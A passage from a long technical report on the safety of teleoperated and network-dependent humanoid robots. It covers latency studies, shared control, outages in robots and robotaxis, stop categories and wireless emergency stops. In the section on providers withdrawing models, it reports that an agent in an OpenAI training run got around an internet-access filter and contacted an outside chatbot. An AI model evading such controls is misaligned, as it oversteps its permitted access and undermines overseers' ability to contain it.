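Surgeons work more slowly and may tolerate somewhat more delay. The review *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications* describes a test in which sixteen medical students used a surgery simulator with delays from 0 to 1,000 ms. Delays under 200 ms were ideal, 300 ms was suitable, 400 to 500 ms might be acceptable, and 800 to 1,000 ms made the work quite difficult. Because the students rated their own performance, these figures reflect how manageable the delays felt and don't establish what would be safe for a patient.

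### Humanoids and headsets

*ExtremControl* reports the most useful delay test on a real humanoid. The test delayed the operator's movement data before it reached the G1's controller, with ten trials per task at each delay.

| Approximate total delay | Ping-pong balls returned | Ball balanced on a paddle | Time to stack cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 80% | 7.3 s | 7.6 s |
| 100 ms | 60% | 3.6 s | 8.3 s |
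| 150 ms | 30% | 1.3 s | 9.5 s |
| 200 ms | 20% | 1.5 s | 10.1 s |

A delay of 200 ms ruined the tasks whose timing depended on a ball, but it added only 2.5 s to cube stacking. Stacking times varied so much between trials that chance could explain part of this difference. The paper doesn't give the number of operators. They apparently wore motion-capture markers rather than a headset for the ball tasks, so those tests don't measure the effect of watching the room through delayed video.

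The available results with headsets provide less evidence about the effects of delay. In *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small humanoid followed its operator's hand with a 220 ms delay and moved two of six blocks to the right place in ten minutes. That is a poor result, but without a comparison at a shorter delay, the delay is only one of many possible causes.

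A headset seems to be a better interface than a flat screen. In *PUPPET* (2026), 30 people controlled TIAGo, a robot on wheels. They averaged 69 s to complete a task with a headset and 95 s with a screen, compared with 72 s when they did the task in person. Only 20 of the 30 were faster with the headset, and the screen users were still improving when the test ended. The experiment did not vary the delay.

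Delay can also make an operator wearing a headset feel sick if the picture lags behind their head movements. *Vision in Action* (2025) avoids this by redrawing the view for each head movement in less than 7 ms, while the robot's head follows more slowly. The operator can then look around smoothly, but the scene they see may be out of date.

Even so, people in the AgiBot team's tests reported discomfort after an average of 19 minutes in a headset, compared with 62 minutes at a flat screen. The team excluded two headset sessions that ended after 3 and 8 minutes. Including them lowers the headset average to about 16 minutes.

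### Leaving balance and collisions to the robot

An operator can leave part of the control to the robot. In *shared control*, the operator's commands and the robot's software jointly determine the movement. A humanoid's operator might point at a shelf or move a virtual hand, while the robot chooses its steps, keeps its balance and avoids hitting its elbow on a door frame. *Supervisory control*, which Ferrell and Sheridan introduced in 1967, leaves more to the robot. The operator sets a goal and the robot works out how to reach it. NASA's Mars rovers work this way because a signal takes minutes to arrive.

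The amount of help the software gives can vary within one task. It may limit the hand to a safe region, hold a grip for a long time or correct a rough path using local sensors. It can also let the arm yield when the hand meets resistance. The AgiBot team had experienced operators try to open a door 30 times with a stiff arm and 30 times with a yielding one. The success rate was 83 per cent with the stiff arm and 100 per cent with the yielding one, and in a sample run the highest contact force fell from 121 to 35 newtons. The test included no added delay, but the robot controls the yielding locally, so a slow link shouldn't affect it much.

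The team also measured how task time changes when a person has fewer parts to steer. Operators used the robot to pick an object off the floor and put it on a table behind the robot. The median time was 35.7 s when they used hand controllers for the whole body. Letting software move the waist reduced it to 26.7 s, and steering the base and head with the headset reduced it to 16.7 s.

There is some direct evidence that a controller on the machine itself compensates for delay. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), people steered a small vehicle remotely. Without steering help, the vehicle's wheel crossed the lane border by 15 cm on a banked road at 1.2 m/s with a 500 ms delay. With its own controller switched on, the vehicle stayed on a test track as the delay grew. The controller only had to follow a lane, which is far simpler than keeping a biped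 upright in a crowded kitchen.

With shared control, a humanoid can use its own sensors and software to avoid some dangers, such as falling when a command arrives late or knocking over a vase when the operator's hand shakes. Its legs may still respond later than its arms. *ExtremControl* notes that its controller has to work out whether a lifted foot means that the operator wants to walk.

With shared control, the operator still sees a delayed picture. If someone enters the room, the operator finds out late and may in the meantime send the robot to where that person is now standing. Collision avoidance may stop the robot from hitting them, but it probably won't stop the robot from pouring hot water next to a child who has just reached for the cup, unless the software can also recognize that danger. A *predictive display*, which lets the operator work in a simulation without delay, doesn't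 show people who have just entered either.

### Can a remote human serve as a safety backup?

A remote operator can prevent an injury only if the video arrives, the operator notices and decides, the command returns and the robot stops before someone gets hurt. A company may say that its robot is safe because a person can always step in, but this is true only for dangers that develop slowly enough to allow all of these steps.

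In the earlier example, a humanoid and a person approached each other at a combined 2.6 m/s, and a robot with its own sensors needed a distance of 1.6 m. If a remote operator watches for people instead, the distance grows to about 2.4 m, assuming 50 ms for the camera, 70 ms for video coding and the network, 200 ms for the operator's reaction and 50 ms before the robot begins to brake. That reaction time applies to an operator who expects the danger and has a finger on the button. If noticing and deciding takes a full second, the robot needs about 4.5 m. The network accounts for only 20 ms of the delay, or 5 cm of the distance, so a better connection would barely help.

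Attention matters much more. If an operator looking after several robots spends five seconds watching another one, the distance grows by a further 13 m. An operator who rarely has to do anything may also stop looking closely, and the headset that gives the best view becomes uncomfortable within about 20 minutes. Even an attentive operator can't react to someone approaching the robot from behind if no camera covers that side.

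The operator's command must override whatever the AI model is doing, and the robot must be able to carry it out without falling over.

A robot whose AI model runs on a server may need a human operator's help because its connection has failed, and the same failure would cut off the operator unless they have an independent connection to the robot.

None of the experiments above tested whether a remote operator could take over a humanoid without warning. The nearest comparison is from surgery. In *Effects of communication delay in the dual cockpit remote robotic surgery system*, eight advisers and eight trainee surgeons operated on pigs with a system that let them pass control between two consoles. The researchers added delays of up to 200 ms and found no significant difference in operating times or in the time needed to switch, though the advisers tended to give lower ratings from 150 ms upwards.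 With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The surgeons were also already following the operation when they took control, whereas someone overseeing a fleet of robots would first have to find out what was happening.

Remote operators are much better suited to problems that can wait. While a robot stands still, they can tell it which of two boxes to take or find a way around a blocked aisle. Robotaxi companies similarly use remote staff to advise cars that drive themselves.

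Researchers tend to rely on someone in the room to handle immediate dangers. In *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (2026), participants steered a robot through a maze with foam walls. Commands typically made the round trip in about 9 ms, but a second experimenter still watched the robot and stepped in when contact with a wall threatened to damage it.

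## Outages and lost connections in robots already in use

At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid went out of control, and several people within arm's reach still had trouble stopping it. Some reports say the robot had lost the connection to its remote control. Nobody has confirmed this, and most other reports of humanoids failing in public are just as hard to check.

Few humanoids work outside pilot projects, so there is little record of how outages affect them. Robotaxis are the closest comparison among large fleets, since they also rely partly on servers and remote staff. The best evidence on what happens when a service ends for good comes from small companion robots, which several companies sold and then stopped supporting.

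### The robot on the floor in Beijing

The Indian broadcaster NDTV (2026) writes that a robot's remote-control connection "reportedly failed" during a demonstration. The robot then toppled onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs. Several engineers tried to restrain it and seemed unable to switch it off right away. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) gives much the same account. In *Robot umanoidi fuori controllo in Cina, i video dei malfunzionamenti*, a report by the Italian news agency Adnkronos, the robot lies on the ground and keeps moving its legs after the remote control stops working. None of the three reports gives a duration or mentions an injury.

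These accounts rest on a video and on posts that circulated with it. NDTV reproduces a post on X claiming that the remote "reportedly died", and Pulse Nigeria reproduces a similar post from a newspaper. Neither post names anyone who knew the cause. RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026) relays a report by the Chinese portal Cnwest that a visitor filmed a robot collapsing at an exhibitor's stand and rolling about while staff tried in vain to calm it. That version doesn't mention a remote control. None of the reports names the robot's maker or includes a comment from the maker or the organiser on the cause.

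The video fits more than one explanation. A humanoid that balances using its own computer shouldn't fall just because a hand controller stops sending signals, so a lost connection would have caused the fall only if the fallback was badly designed or missing. The robot may also have fallen for some other reason. Software trained to keep a standing robot upright receives unfamiliar readings when the robot is on its back, and may keep moving the legs to correct a tilt that it can't correct. In that case, the lost connection would explain only why the staff couldn't stop the robot.

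Either way, the staff had no quick means of stopping the robot or didn't manage to use it. Engineers hesitate to cut power to a standing biped because it will fall, but this one was already on the floor. Switching its joints to damping, as Luo and colleagues' software does on any stop, would have ended the thrashing with little risk.

Public databases add little. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) is an AI-written entry in an online monitor of AI incidents. It groups the thrashing robot with others that ran into barriers or broke at the waist, and attributes all the events to "technical failures". Its reasons for classifying the events as an incident concern only a robot that crashed while running. The entry gives no information about whether any robot lost its connection.

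### A hug in Xi'an and a collapse in Taipei

Four months earlier, a humanoid at a university sports meet in Xi'an moved towards a student during a dance and put its arms around her (Ticong, *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns*, 2026). Staff pulled it away, and she was not injured. Rediff's *Robot's Unexpected Hug Sparks AI Safety Debate In China* (2026), which draws on two Chinese news outlets, reports conflicting explanations. The company that supplied the robot blamed signal interference from several drones flying at the event, while a university staff member blamed a malfunction of the AI program.

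Both had an interest in their own version, and neither published a log that could settle the matter. The drones could plausibly have caused lost messages, since many drones use the same radio bands as Wi-Fi. They are less likely to have caused the hug directly, because digital links normally check each message and discard damaged ones, so interference tends to leave a robot without commands instead of giving it wrong ones. Gao Huan, a researcher at Chongqing Normal University, pointed out that stage robots usually follow a stored script of movements and can touch a performer who is not where the script assumes. A robot that missed a position correction or a stop command could have carried out an ordinary dance move in the wrong place.

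Gao also asked why the robot could still reach a person once it had begun to behave abnormally. That question stands regardless of who is right about the drones. Interference is foreseeable at any event with a crowd, so a robot that relies on a radio link for safety near people should be able to deal with it.

The chip maker Qualcomm also blamed a communication failure after a humanoid collapsed on stage at Computex, a technology fair in Taipei, in the summer of 2026. The robot had walked onto the stage and stood beside a Qualcomm executive, then collapsed during his presentation. Qualcomm told Tom's Hardware (2026) that "a brief communication glitch" had triggered a fault and started a controlled shutdown. According to the company, the robot lowered itself to its knees in a "safe-collapse" sequence, as designed.

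Reporters who watched the video described a less orderly scene. TechSpot, which identifies the robot as a 4NE1 Gen 3.5, says it folded backwards on itself. Several people covered it, struggled to carry it off and dropped it on the way out. The statement came from the chip supplier, Qualcomm, which told TechRadar (2026) that the robot ran on its hardware but was not its own humanoid.

"Communication" could mean a wireless link, but it could equally mean the wiring between the robot's main computer and its motors. A glitch inside the body can bring down a robot that has no network connection, so the statement doesn't establish that a network caused the collapse. The case still shows that the effects of a failure can last longer than the failure itself. Qualcomm described the glitch as brief, but the robot did not get up again and the demonstration ended. When a robot's fallback is to collapse,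 even a momentary fault leaves it needing several people's help.

If a communication failure caused all three incidents, the robots reacted to it in very different ways. One thrashed, one touched a person and one shut itself down. A robot's reaction to a lost message depends on whether its designers chose a fallback, and which one.

### Agility Robotics' warehouse fleet

Exhibition robots are often prototypes, and they work in halls full of other people's radio equipment. The American company Agility Robotics rents out humanoids that already work in warehouses and factories. In a talk in Seattle on 26 March 2026, two of its engineers described how the company runs them. Their slides, *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems* (Bogle and Corpuz, 2026), are the most informative first-hand account of how a humanoid fleet depends on a network.

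Corpuz and Bogle describe a robot as a computer with limited power "on unreliable WiFi" that is connected to the cloud and also moves. Its own software includes perception, control and the robot's skills. According to the talk's abstract, Arc, the program that assigns work to the robots, runs in AWS, Amazon's cloud service. A second platform handles the robots' identities and software updates. During an outage, a robot would therefore presumably still be able to see and stand, but would get no new jobs from the cloud.

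Arc has to cope with connections that drop and return, and the engineers list several techniques for this. Suppose a robot moves a box from a shelf to a conveyor belt on Arc's command, but the Wi-Fi drops before it can report back. The robot has recorded the job as finished, while Arc still has it recorded as open. *Edge buffering* keeps the report on site until the connection returns, and the two records can then be reconciled. In the meantime, Arc may send the command again. If the command is "move a box", the robot moves a second box. If it is "make sure that box 14 is on the belt", the robot does nothing because the box is already there. Engineers call the second kind of command *idempotent*, meaning that it has the same effect whether it arrives once or several times.

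The slides also recommend an explicit "unknown" state. Without one, software might keep listing a robot in aisle 3, its last reported location, even if the robot has moved. The warehouse could then send a second robot, or a person, into the same aisle as the first.

Walking makes the problem worse because a robot moves in and out of good coverage, and perhaps from one Wi-Fi transmitter to another. The cloud adds a shared point of failure. One slide describes this as "Cloud Dependency = Blast Radius", using engineers' slang for how much a single failure takes down. On 20 October 2025, a fault in AWS's Virginia region disrupted services around the world for about 15 hours. Bogle and Corpuz don't say whether it affected Agility's robots.

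Updates create another shared risk. The device platform manages chargers and safety systems as well as robots, and it delivers software, AI models, calibrations and passwords over the network. A faulty update could therefore disable many machines even when their connections are working.

When something fails, Agility's on-call engineers can get temporary, logged access to a device, with a special route for emergencies. The device opens the connection, which is good for security but means that remote staff can't reach a robot that has lost its link, so someone on site has to deal with it.

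Bogle and Corpuz prioritize repairing failures quickly over preventing them. They propose faster detection, automatic alerts and a target for the share of time that robots are available. Faster repairs limit lost working time, but each outage, however short, is still another chance for the fallback to go wrong.

The two engineers have no obvious reason to exaggerate how bad the Wi-Fi is, and their slides were meant for specialists who would recognise false claims. But the slides don't include how many outages there were, how long they lasted or what a robot holding a box does when the link fails. They establish that intermittent links are a routine problem for a working humanoid fleet, without showing how often they interrupt work.

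### When a whole fleet of robotaxis stops

Robotaxis use onboard computers to drive, much as most humanoids use them to balance. The cars also use mobile networks to receive jobs and ask remote staff for advice. A robotaxi can stop without falling over, so its fallback is simpler than a humanoid's, but many robotaxis stopping in the same streets causes problems.

On 28 June 2022, nearly 60 robotaxis in San Francisco run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors, lost contact with a company server over about 90 minutes, according to internal messages that *Wired* reported the following month. The cars stopped where they were, some of them on pedestrian crossings. Staff couldn't steer them aside remotely, so they had to collect some in person. This is the clearest example of a lost connection among the robotaxi cases, although the details come from leaked messages, not an official investigation.

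On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut in San Francisco that affected about 130,000 customers and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but its cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said a few days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that so many requests had arrived at once that a backlog built up. Cars waited in the road for answers and added to the congestion. The company suspended rides that evening and resumed them the next day.

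For a single car, waiting for confirmation is sound because the junction is unusual, the delay is short and other drivers can go round. Waiting becomes a problem when many cars need answers at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask one question an hour and each answer takes a remote worker 30 seconds. Twenty workers can give 2,400 answers an hour, more than twice as many as the cars need. If a power cut then makes each car ask again after every ten minutes of driving, the same workers can answer each car only once every 25 minutes. Each car spends ten of those minutes driving and 15 standing still, so at any moment about 600 of the 1,000 cars are blocking a road.

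These numbers are invented, but they show that the delay can become severe even when every car, worker and network link does what it should. In reality, stopped cars also create obstacles that give other cars reason to ask for help. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the number of requests for help, but it also removes a human check in the conditions for which the company had introduced it.

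Waymo's explanation is detailed and fits what people filmed in the streets, but it is the company's own account. The figure of 7,000 is a count of successes, and Waymo didn't say how many cars got stuck or for how long. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services in the state, said it was looking into the event.

Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had a larger stoppage in the Chinese city of Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. At least 100 cars stopped in traffic, some on fast elevated roads, where getting out can be more dangerous than staying inside. Police said passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt, but press reports described people waiting in the cars for more than an hour.

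Police first attributed the Wuhan stoppage to a "system failure", which could mean a network fault, a failed server or an error in software that every car carried. A software error in the cars would not be an outage, so Wuhan is only weak evidence about lost connections, though it is good evidence that a shared fault can affect many cars at once. Again, stopping was sensible for a single faulty car but created a hazard when a hundred cars did it together.

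In a warehouse with a hundred humanoids, a power cut might disable the Wi-Fi and the lights together, and all the robots would need human help just when the staff were busiest. Designers can reduce the danger by having each robot first use its own sensors to move out of the way, and by letting the robots resume a few at a time. They can't simply copy robotaxis, which can pull over at the roadside, because a humanoid carrying a load on a staircase has no similar place to stop.

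### Companion robots whose servers closed

A stopped robotaxi usually moves again within hours, but owners of Moxie, a talking robot for children, faced a permanent loss in December 2024. Its American maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing because an investor had pulled out of a funding round. The robot cost about 800 dollars and relied on the company's servers for conversation. Without them, its motors, screen and microphone would still work, but it could no longer hold a conversation. Embodied said that it could not offer refunds and did not know how long the servers would keep running. It also offered to help parents explain the loss to their children.

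Some members of the technical team then prepared a final update that let owners connect their robots to OpenMoxie, a substitute server they could run on a home computer. Owners had to install the update while the company's own servers were still running. OpenMoxie replaced the bankrupt company's servers but still relied on OpenAI's hosted model to generate conversation, so owners also needed an OpenAI account. A parent without technical experience would have found this difficult.

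Owners of Jibo, a small tabletop robot, had fared worse. Jibo began as a crowdfunding project in 2014 and went on sale in 2017 for about 900 dollars. The company sold its assets in 2018. In March 2019, the robots told their owners that the servers behind most of their abilities would soon be switched off, thanked them and danced. The Japanese group NTT, which was interested in health care and education, later acquired the technology. This did not restore service for existing owners, who had no official substitute server.

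Both closures are well documented because the companies announced them and many owners reported what happened. They are weaker evidence about physical danger, since a tabletop robot that stops working can't hurt anyone. A humanoid with its balance control and VLA onboard could probably keep working after its maker closed, unless it needed the maker's login server to start, but it would get no more security updates. A heavy robot that still walks but is no longer maintained may be worse to leave behind than one that stops.

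How much Moxie's owners could save depended on decisions that Embodied made in its last weeks. Before buying a humanoid that depends on a network, a customer could ask for the same things, such as a way to change the server's address, software for a local server, and a model that can run without the maker. A company that is running out of money may have no engineers left to provide them later.

### When the provider of a model withdraws it

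A robot can lose its AI model even when the robot's maker is doing well. On 20 September 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around a filter on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. Within days, OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

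Inference means running a finished model, which is also what customers pay for, and tool use means letting the model call other programs. Read literally, the sentence could have covered customers' use. But the Associated Press and other news agencies described a pause in training, and none reported that customers lost access. No robot is known to have stopped because of the pause.

The wording matters for robots because a planner such as Gemini Robotics ER 2 moves a robot by calling the robot's functions, which is a form of tool use. If a provider switched off tool use for such a model but left text answers working, the robot might still be able to talk about a task but not start it. A watchdog that only checks whether the server replies would miss this failure. It would have to check whether the replies still contain usable commands.

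In January 2025, OpenAI deliberately cut off a machine by ending the access of an engineer who had connected its voice service to a motorised rifle mount that aimed and fired on spoken orders. The company said he had broken its rules on weapons. Few people would object to that decision, which shows that a provider's power to withdraw a model can also protect the public. The owner of a household robot would want to know for what other reasons a provider might withdraw access, and how much warning it would give.

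Providers also routinely retire old models, usually on a date announced in advance. The robot's maker then has to test a replacement, which may interpret the same instruction differently. This kind of failure is slower than a dropped connection, but it could cause trouble without any outage, for example if a robot told to "put it away" starts choosing a different cupboard.

### What the record leaves out

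The table lists the source of each explanation and any duration given.

| Case | What reportedly failed | Who gave this explanation | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, Beijing, August 2026 | Link to the remote control | Unnamed sources and social media | Not given |
| Humanoid, Xi'an, April 2026 | Radio signal or AI program | Supplier and university disagree | Not given |
| Humanoid, Taipei, summer 2026 | Unspecified communication | Supplier of the chip | "Brief"; the robot did not recover on stage |
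| Agility's humanoids | Wi-Fi, intermittently | The company's engineers | Not given |
| Cruise, June 2022 | Contact with a server | Leaked company messages | About 90 minutes |
| Waymo, December 2025 | Traffic lights, then timely answers from remote staff | The company | Rides resumed the next day |
| Baidu, March 2026 | Unspecified system | Police, as a first finding | Over an hour for some passengers |
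| Moxie and Jibo | The makers' servers | The makers | Permanent |

None of the explanations for the humanoid incidents comes from an independent investigation. On 3 February 2026, a humanoid at a shopping mall in Chengdu collided with an elderly spectator, who went to hospital. Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding* reports that even details of the manufacturer did not become public. The published information neither suggests that a lost connection caused the collision nor rules it out.

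Makers can also decide how much to explain about a failure. After its humanoid Iron fell at a presentation in Shenzhen on 31 January 2026, the car maker Xpeng said that the robot had walked normally several times and fallen only once. Unitree had not commented three days after its new H2-X lost part of a leg in a failed side flip that October, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). A fall after a flip probably has nothing to do with a network, but if a maker stayed silent after a fall in a warehouse, other users of that robot would not know about a fault that theirs might also have.

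Humanoid makers have no common system for reporting incidents, whereas robotaxi companies in the United States must report crashes to the federal road safety agency. Crash reports would still miss many of the events described here, since a car can block a junction for an hour without crashing. A useful incident report on a humanoid would include when the last valid command arrived, when the watchdog reacted, what the robot did next and how someone finally stopped it. Most of this should already be in the robot's logs.

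The public is much more likely to learn of a failure if someone filmed it. Robots at fairs and on stages fail in front of hundreds of people with phones, while a humanoid that freezes in a warehouse at night may leave only an entry in a private log. The videos therefore overrepresent prototypes and dramatic reactions, and they may capture only a small share of all failures.

No one publishes how many hours humanoids have worked, so the three or four known incidents can't be turned into a rate. If a fleet worked 30,000 hours without a dangerous reaction to a lost link, statisticians could say with 95 per cent confidence that such reactions happen less than once in 10,000 hours under those conditions. Fifteen robots working 2,000 hours each would reach that total in a year. But if their Wi-Fi never failed, the fallback would be untested, so the number of disconnections matters more. Three hundred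 disconnections without a dangerous reaction would put the chance of such a reaction below 1 per cent per disconnection, with the same confidence, and a maker could produce that many on purpose in a few days.

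## Stopping a humanoid: standards, tests and designs

A maker can test a robot by cutting its network link, but someone first has to decide how the robot should react. Most industrial machines should stop their motors. A standing humanoid needs its motors running to stay upright, so its designers have to choose more carefully how it stops and what may trigger the stop.

### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways of stopping. In a category 0 stop, the motors lose power immediately. In category 1, they bring the machine to rest and then lose power. In category 2, they bring it to rest and keep their power, so they can hold it in place.

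*Stop Category*, a page in the robot maker Rainbow Robotics' manual, advises against category 0 stops unless they are unavoidable, because they can wear out the joint brakes. After a category 0 or 1 stop, someone has to restart the robot. On the modular arms in RobCo's *Safety Specifications (preliminary)*, a category 1 stop cuts the power after 300 ms.

The stop category describes how a machine stops, while "emergency stop" and "protective stop" describe what triggers it. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a button. A safety system triggers a protective stop, for example when a sensor detects someone in a zone the robot is about to enter. An emergency stop has to end with the power off, so IEC 60204-1 allows only categories 0 and 1 for it. A protective stop can also be category 2, which lets the robot resume without a restart.

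Both ManualsLib's *Robot stopping functions* and Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* warn that an emergency stop can supplement other safeguards but not replace them. It works only if someone notices the danger and reaches the button in time. On Doosan's arms, a user can end some protective stops by pushing the arm by hand. A humanoid with this feature would have to distinguish such a push from a collision while keeping its balance.

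### Why cutting the power can injure someone

An industrial arm is usually bolted to the floor, and brakes clamp its joints when the power goes off, but a humanoid has nothing to hold it up. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans argues that a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, can be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted it, because a walking humanoid can no longer catch itself. Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety* adds that losing communication can make a fall unavoidable. Bivans is technology chief of FORT Robotics, which sells wireless safety controls, and Synapticon sells motor electronics, so both companies profit from the problem, though the physics is simple enough to check independently.

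Brakes in the legs would not keep a walking humanoid from falling. By the pendulum formula, the capture point of a humanoid walking at 1 m/s is about 30 cm ahead of its centre of mass, well beyond its toes. If all its joints locked at that moment, it would topple forwards as a rigid body.

*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, gives the average humanoid's height as 163 cm and its weight as 66 kg. Suppose a robot of this size is standing and holding a 10 kg box 1.1 m above the floor and 40 cm in front of its body. A worker is crouching 80 cm away to pick up a label when someone stops the robot.

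In a category 0 stop, the robot's hands and legs go limp. The box hits the floor about half a second later at 4.6 m/s. The falling body releases about 490 joules, as much energy as the box would gain in a five-metre drop. If the robot tips forwards instead of slumping, its head and arms can land on the colleague.

In a category 1 stop, the outcome depends on what the robot does before the power goes off. If it only halts its limbs and loses power after 300 ms, it still falls the same way. If it first puts the box down and kneels, it might need three seconds. The colleague can get away in that time, but the robot is lowering itself into the space where she is crouching. Kneeling also requires working motors and balance software. If someone pressed the button because the balance software had failed, the robot can't kneel safely, so the power has to go off after a time limit whether or not the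 robot has knelt.

In a category 2 stop, the robot stays on its feet with the box in its hands. This is the gentlest outcome for the colleague unless the box has trapped her hand against a shelf, because the robot then keeps it trapped. Standing still is also harder for a biped than for a robot arm. After a category 2 stop, an arm's safety system monitors the joints and cuts the power if they move out of position. A humanoid has to move its legs slightly to balance, so an equally strict monitor would cut the power and make it fall.

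Dropping the box also puts the robot at risk. To hold 10 kg that far out, the robot has to lean back far enough to shift its own centre of mass about 6 cm. If it lets go, its balance controller has only a few tenths of a second to correct the lean.

| Stop | The box | The robot | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | Falls at once | Falls at once | Anyone nearby |
| Category 1, power off after 300 ms | Falls after 300 ms | Falls after 300 ms | Anyone nearby |
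| Category 1, with a controlled descent | Reaches the floor in the robot's hands | Kneels, then loses power | Anyone below; failed balance software |
| Category 2 | Stays in the robot's hands | Keeps balancing | A trapped person; a later loss of power |

The right choice therefore depends on the robot's posture. A humanoid that is already lying down, like the one that thrashed about in Beijing, can lose power with little risk, while a standing one should first get down or keep balancing. A designer could have the robot choose by posture, but the posture sensor would then be part of the safety function, because a wrong reading could cut power to a standing robot.

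### What the standards cover

ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard that now contains the separation formula, sets reliability levels for safety functions such as the emergency stop. Hoffmann (2024), in slides for a university course on humanoids, quotes an earlier edition's requirement of "performance level d" with a "category 3" structure. Level d allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation, or about 114 years. Category 3 means that no single fault may disable the function, and is unrelated to the stop categories. The 2025 edition sets out its requirements for safety functions in more detail.

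BSI, the British standards body, points out that ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot that moves around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks, ISO 3691-4, excludes machines that have to balance. A factory humanoid's arms could therefore fully meet ISO 10218 even if its maker has not shown what happens when the robot falls.

ISO 13482 covers non-industrial robots, including home robots. Its 2014 edition requires makers to address the risk of a robot tipping over, including when it carries a load. A draft revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), covers service robots for personal and commercial use. Voting on the draft closed in November 2024, but in spring 2026 a catalogue still listed the new edition as unpublished. Prather and Keller note that most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable without active control.

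ISO is drafting a separate standard for balancing robots, ISO/CD 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It applies to robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, and the committee's experts had begun to comment on it. A wider vote normally follows before publication. *ISO 25785 Humanoid Safety Standards*, on the anonymous website Humanoid Liability, estimates publication in 2027, which is plausible but weakly supported. Europe may adopt the standard too, since DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* lists an adoption project that began in March 2026.

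ISO's public summary of the draft says which robots it covers, but not how they should stop. The draft covers use in workplaces that restrict public access, so it excludes a humanoid in a kitchen, in a shop or on a stage. It also excludes robots that carry molten metal or acid, and those whose speed and direction are "solely" under an operator's control, for example by remote control. A humanoid that an AI model usually steers, with a person taking over now and then, is presumably still covered, but a maker might argue otherwise.

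A second part will cover how a company installs such robots for a particular job. It may include requirements for a site's Wi-Fi and stop buttons.

Prather and Keller say standards are most urgently needed for stability. They suggest that the standards body ASTM should lead on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety limits. Almost any design would look good if the robot were tested standing still with empty hands, so a useful test would trigger the stop at random moments in the robot's stride, with and without a load. It would record how long the robot kept moving and how much floor its body covered.

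Until such standards exist, the main protection is distance. Peggy Johnson, chief executive of Agility Robotics, told Nikkei Asia that all humanoids have to work in a "work cell" that keeps people away, according to OODA Loop's *Safety still the main hurdle for humanoid robot industry, says Agility CEO*. If nobody can get within falling distance, even a category 0 stop damages only the robot and its load. A family with a humanoid in its kitchen doesn't have this protection.

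### How a wireless emergency stop works

A robot arm's emergency stop button is normally connected by a cable. A walking robot can't drag a cable behind it, and a button on its back is little use to someone who would have to reach past its arms to press it. Humanoids therefore often need a wireless button as well.

A wireless stop button is safer if the handset sends an "all is well" message many times a second and pressing the button interrupts it. If no valid message arrives within a set time, a receiver on the robot triggers the stop. The robot therefore also stops if the handset has a flat battery or a broken aerial, or if someone carries it out of range. If the handset instead sent a stop message only when someone pressed the button, the robot would keep going whenever the battery was flat or another radio drowned out the message.

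Each message normally carries a running number, an identity code and a checksum (a number calculated from the message's contents). With these, the receiver can reject messages that are damaged, old or meant for another robot. The receiver should act directly on the motor controllers. If its signal had to pass through the program that runs the AI model, a crash of that program could disable the button.

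The drawback is that every radio dropout longer than the waiting time triggers a stop. A false stop usually interrupts an arm's work for a few minutes, but it makes a humanoid kneel down or fall over. If 100 humanoids each lost the signal for that long once per shift, and 1 per cent of their controlled descents ended in a fall, the fleet would have 100 unnecessary stops and, on average, one fall per shift. As with the watchdog, a longer waiting time would reduce both but delay the real stops.

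Designers can reduce this trade-off by stopping the robot in two steps. At the first gap in the signal, the robot makes a category 2 stop and keeps balancing. If the signal returns within a few seconds, the robot resumes, so a short dropout causes only a pause. If the gap continues, or the handset signals that someone has pressed the button, the robot kneels and cuts its power. If someone presses the button during a dropout, the robot stands still just as quickly but takes longer to power down.

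Extending the same signal over the internet would be a poor idea, because every outage would stop every robot. A remote operator without such a signal can still send an ordinary command to stop and hold, but it may never arrive, so nobody should rely on it in an emergency. The emergency stop has to work over a short local radio link, with someone on site to use it.

### Reactions to a lost data link

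When the link that carries images and action chunks fails, nobody has necessarily asked the robot to stop, so its designers can choose the fallback more freely than they can for a lost emergency-stop signal. This works only if the two signals are separate. If both depend on the same radio message, the robot can't distinguish a Wi-Fi dropout from a person pressing the button. It then has to treat every dropout as a possible emergency stop, which rules out fallbacks such as walking to its charging station.

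| Reaction | When it makes sense | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the arms and keep balancing | Light load, clear surroundings, short outage | The robot is pressing on someone, holding something hot or blocking an exit |
| Finish the chunk | The rest is short and nothing else is moving | A person has arrived since the last image |
| Sit or kneel | Long outage on a flat, empty floor | A child or pet is below, or the robot is on stairs |
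| Walk to a safe place | The robot can navigate and avoid people by itself | The route is crowded, or many robots set off together |
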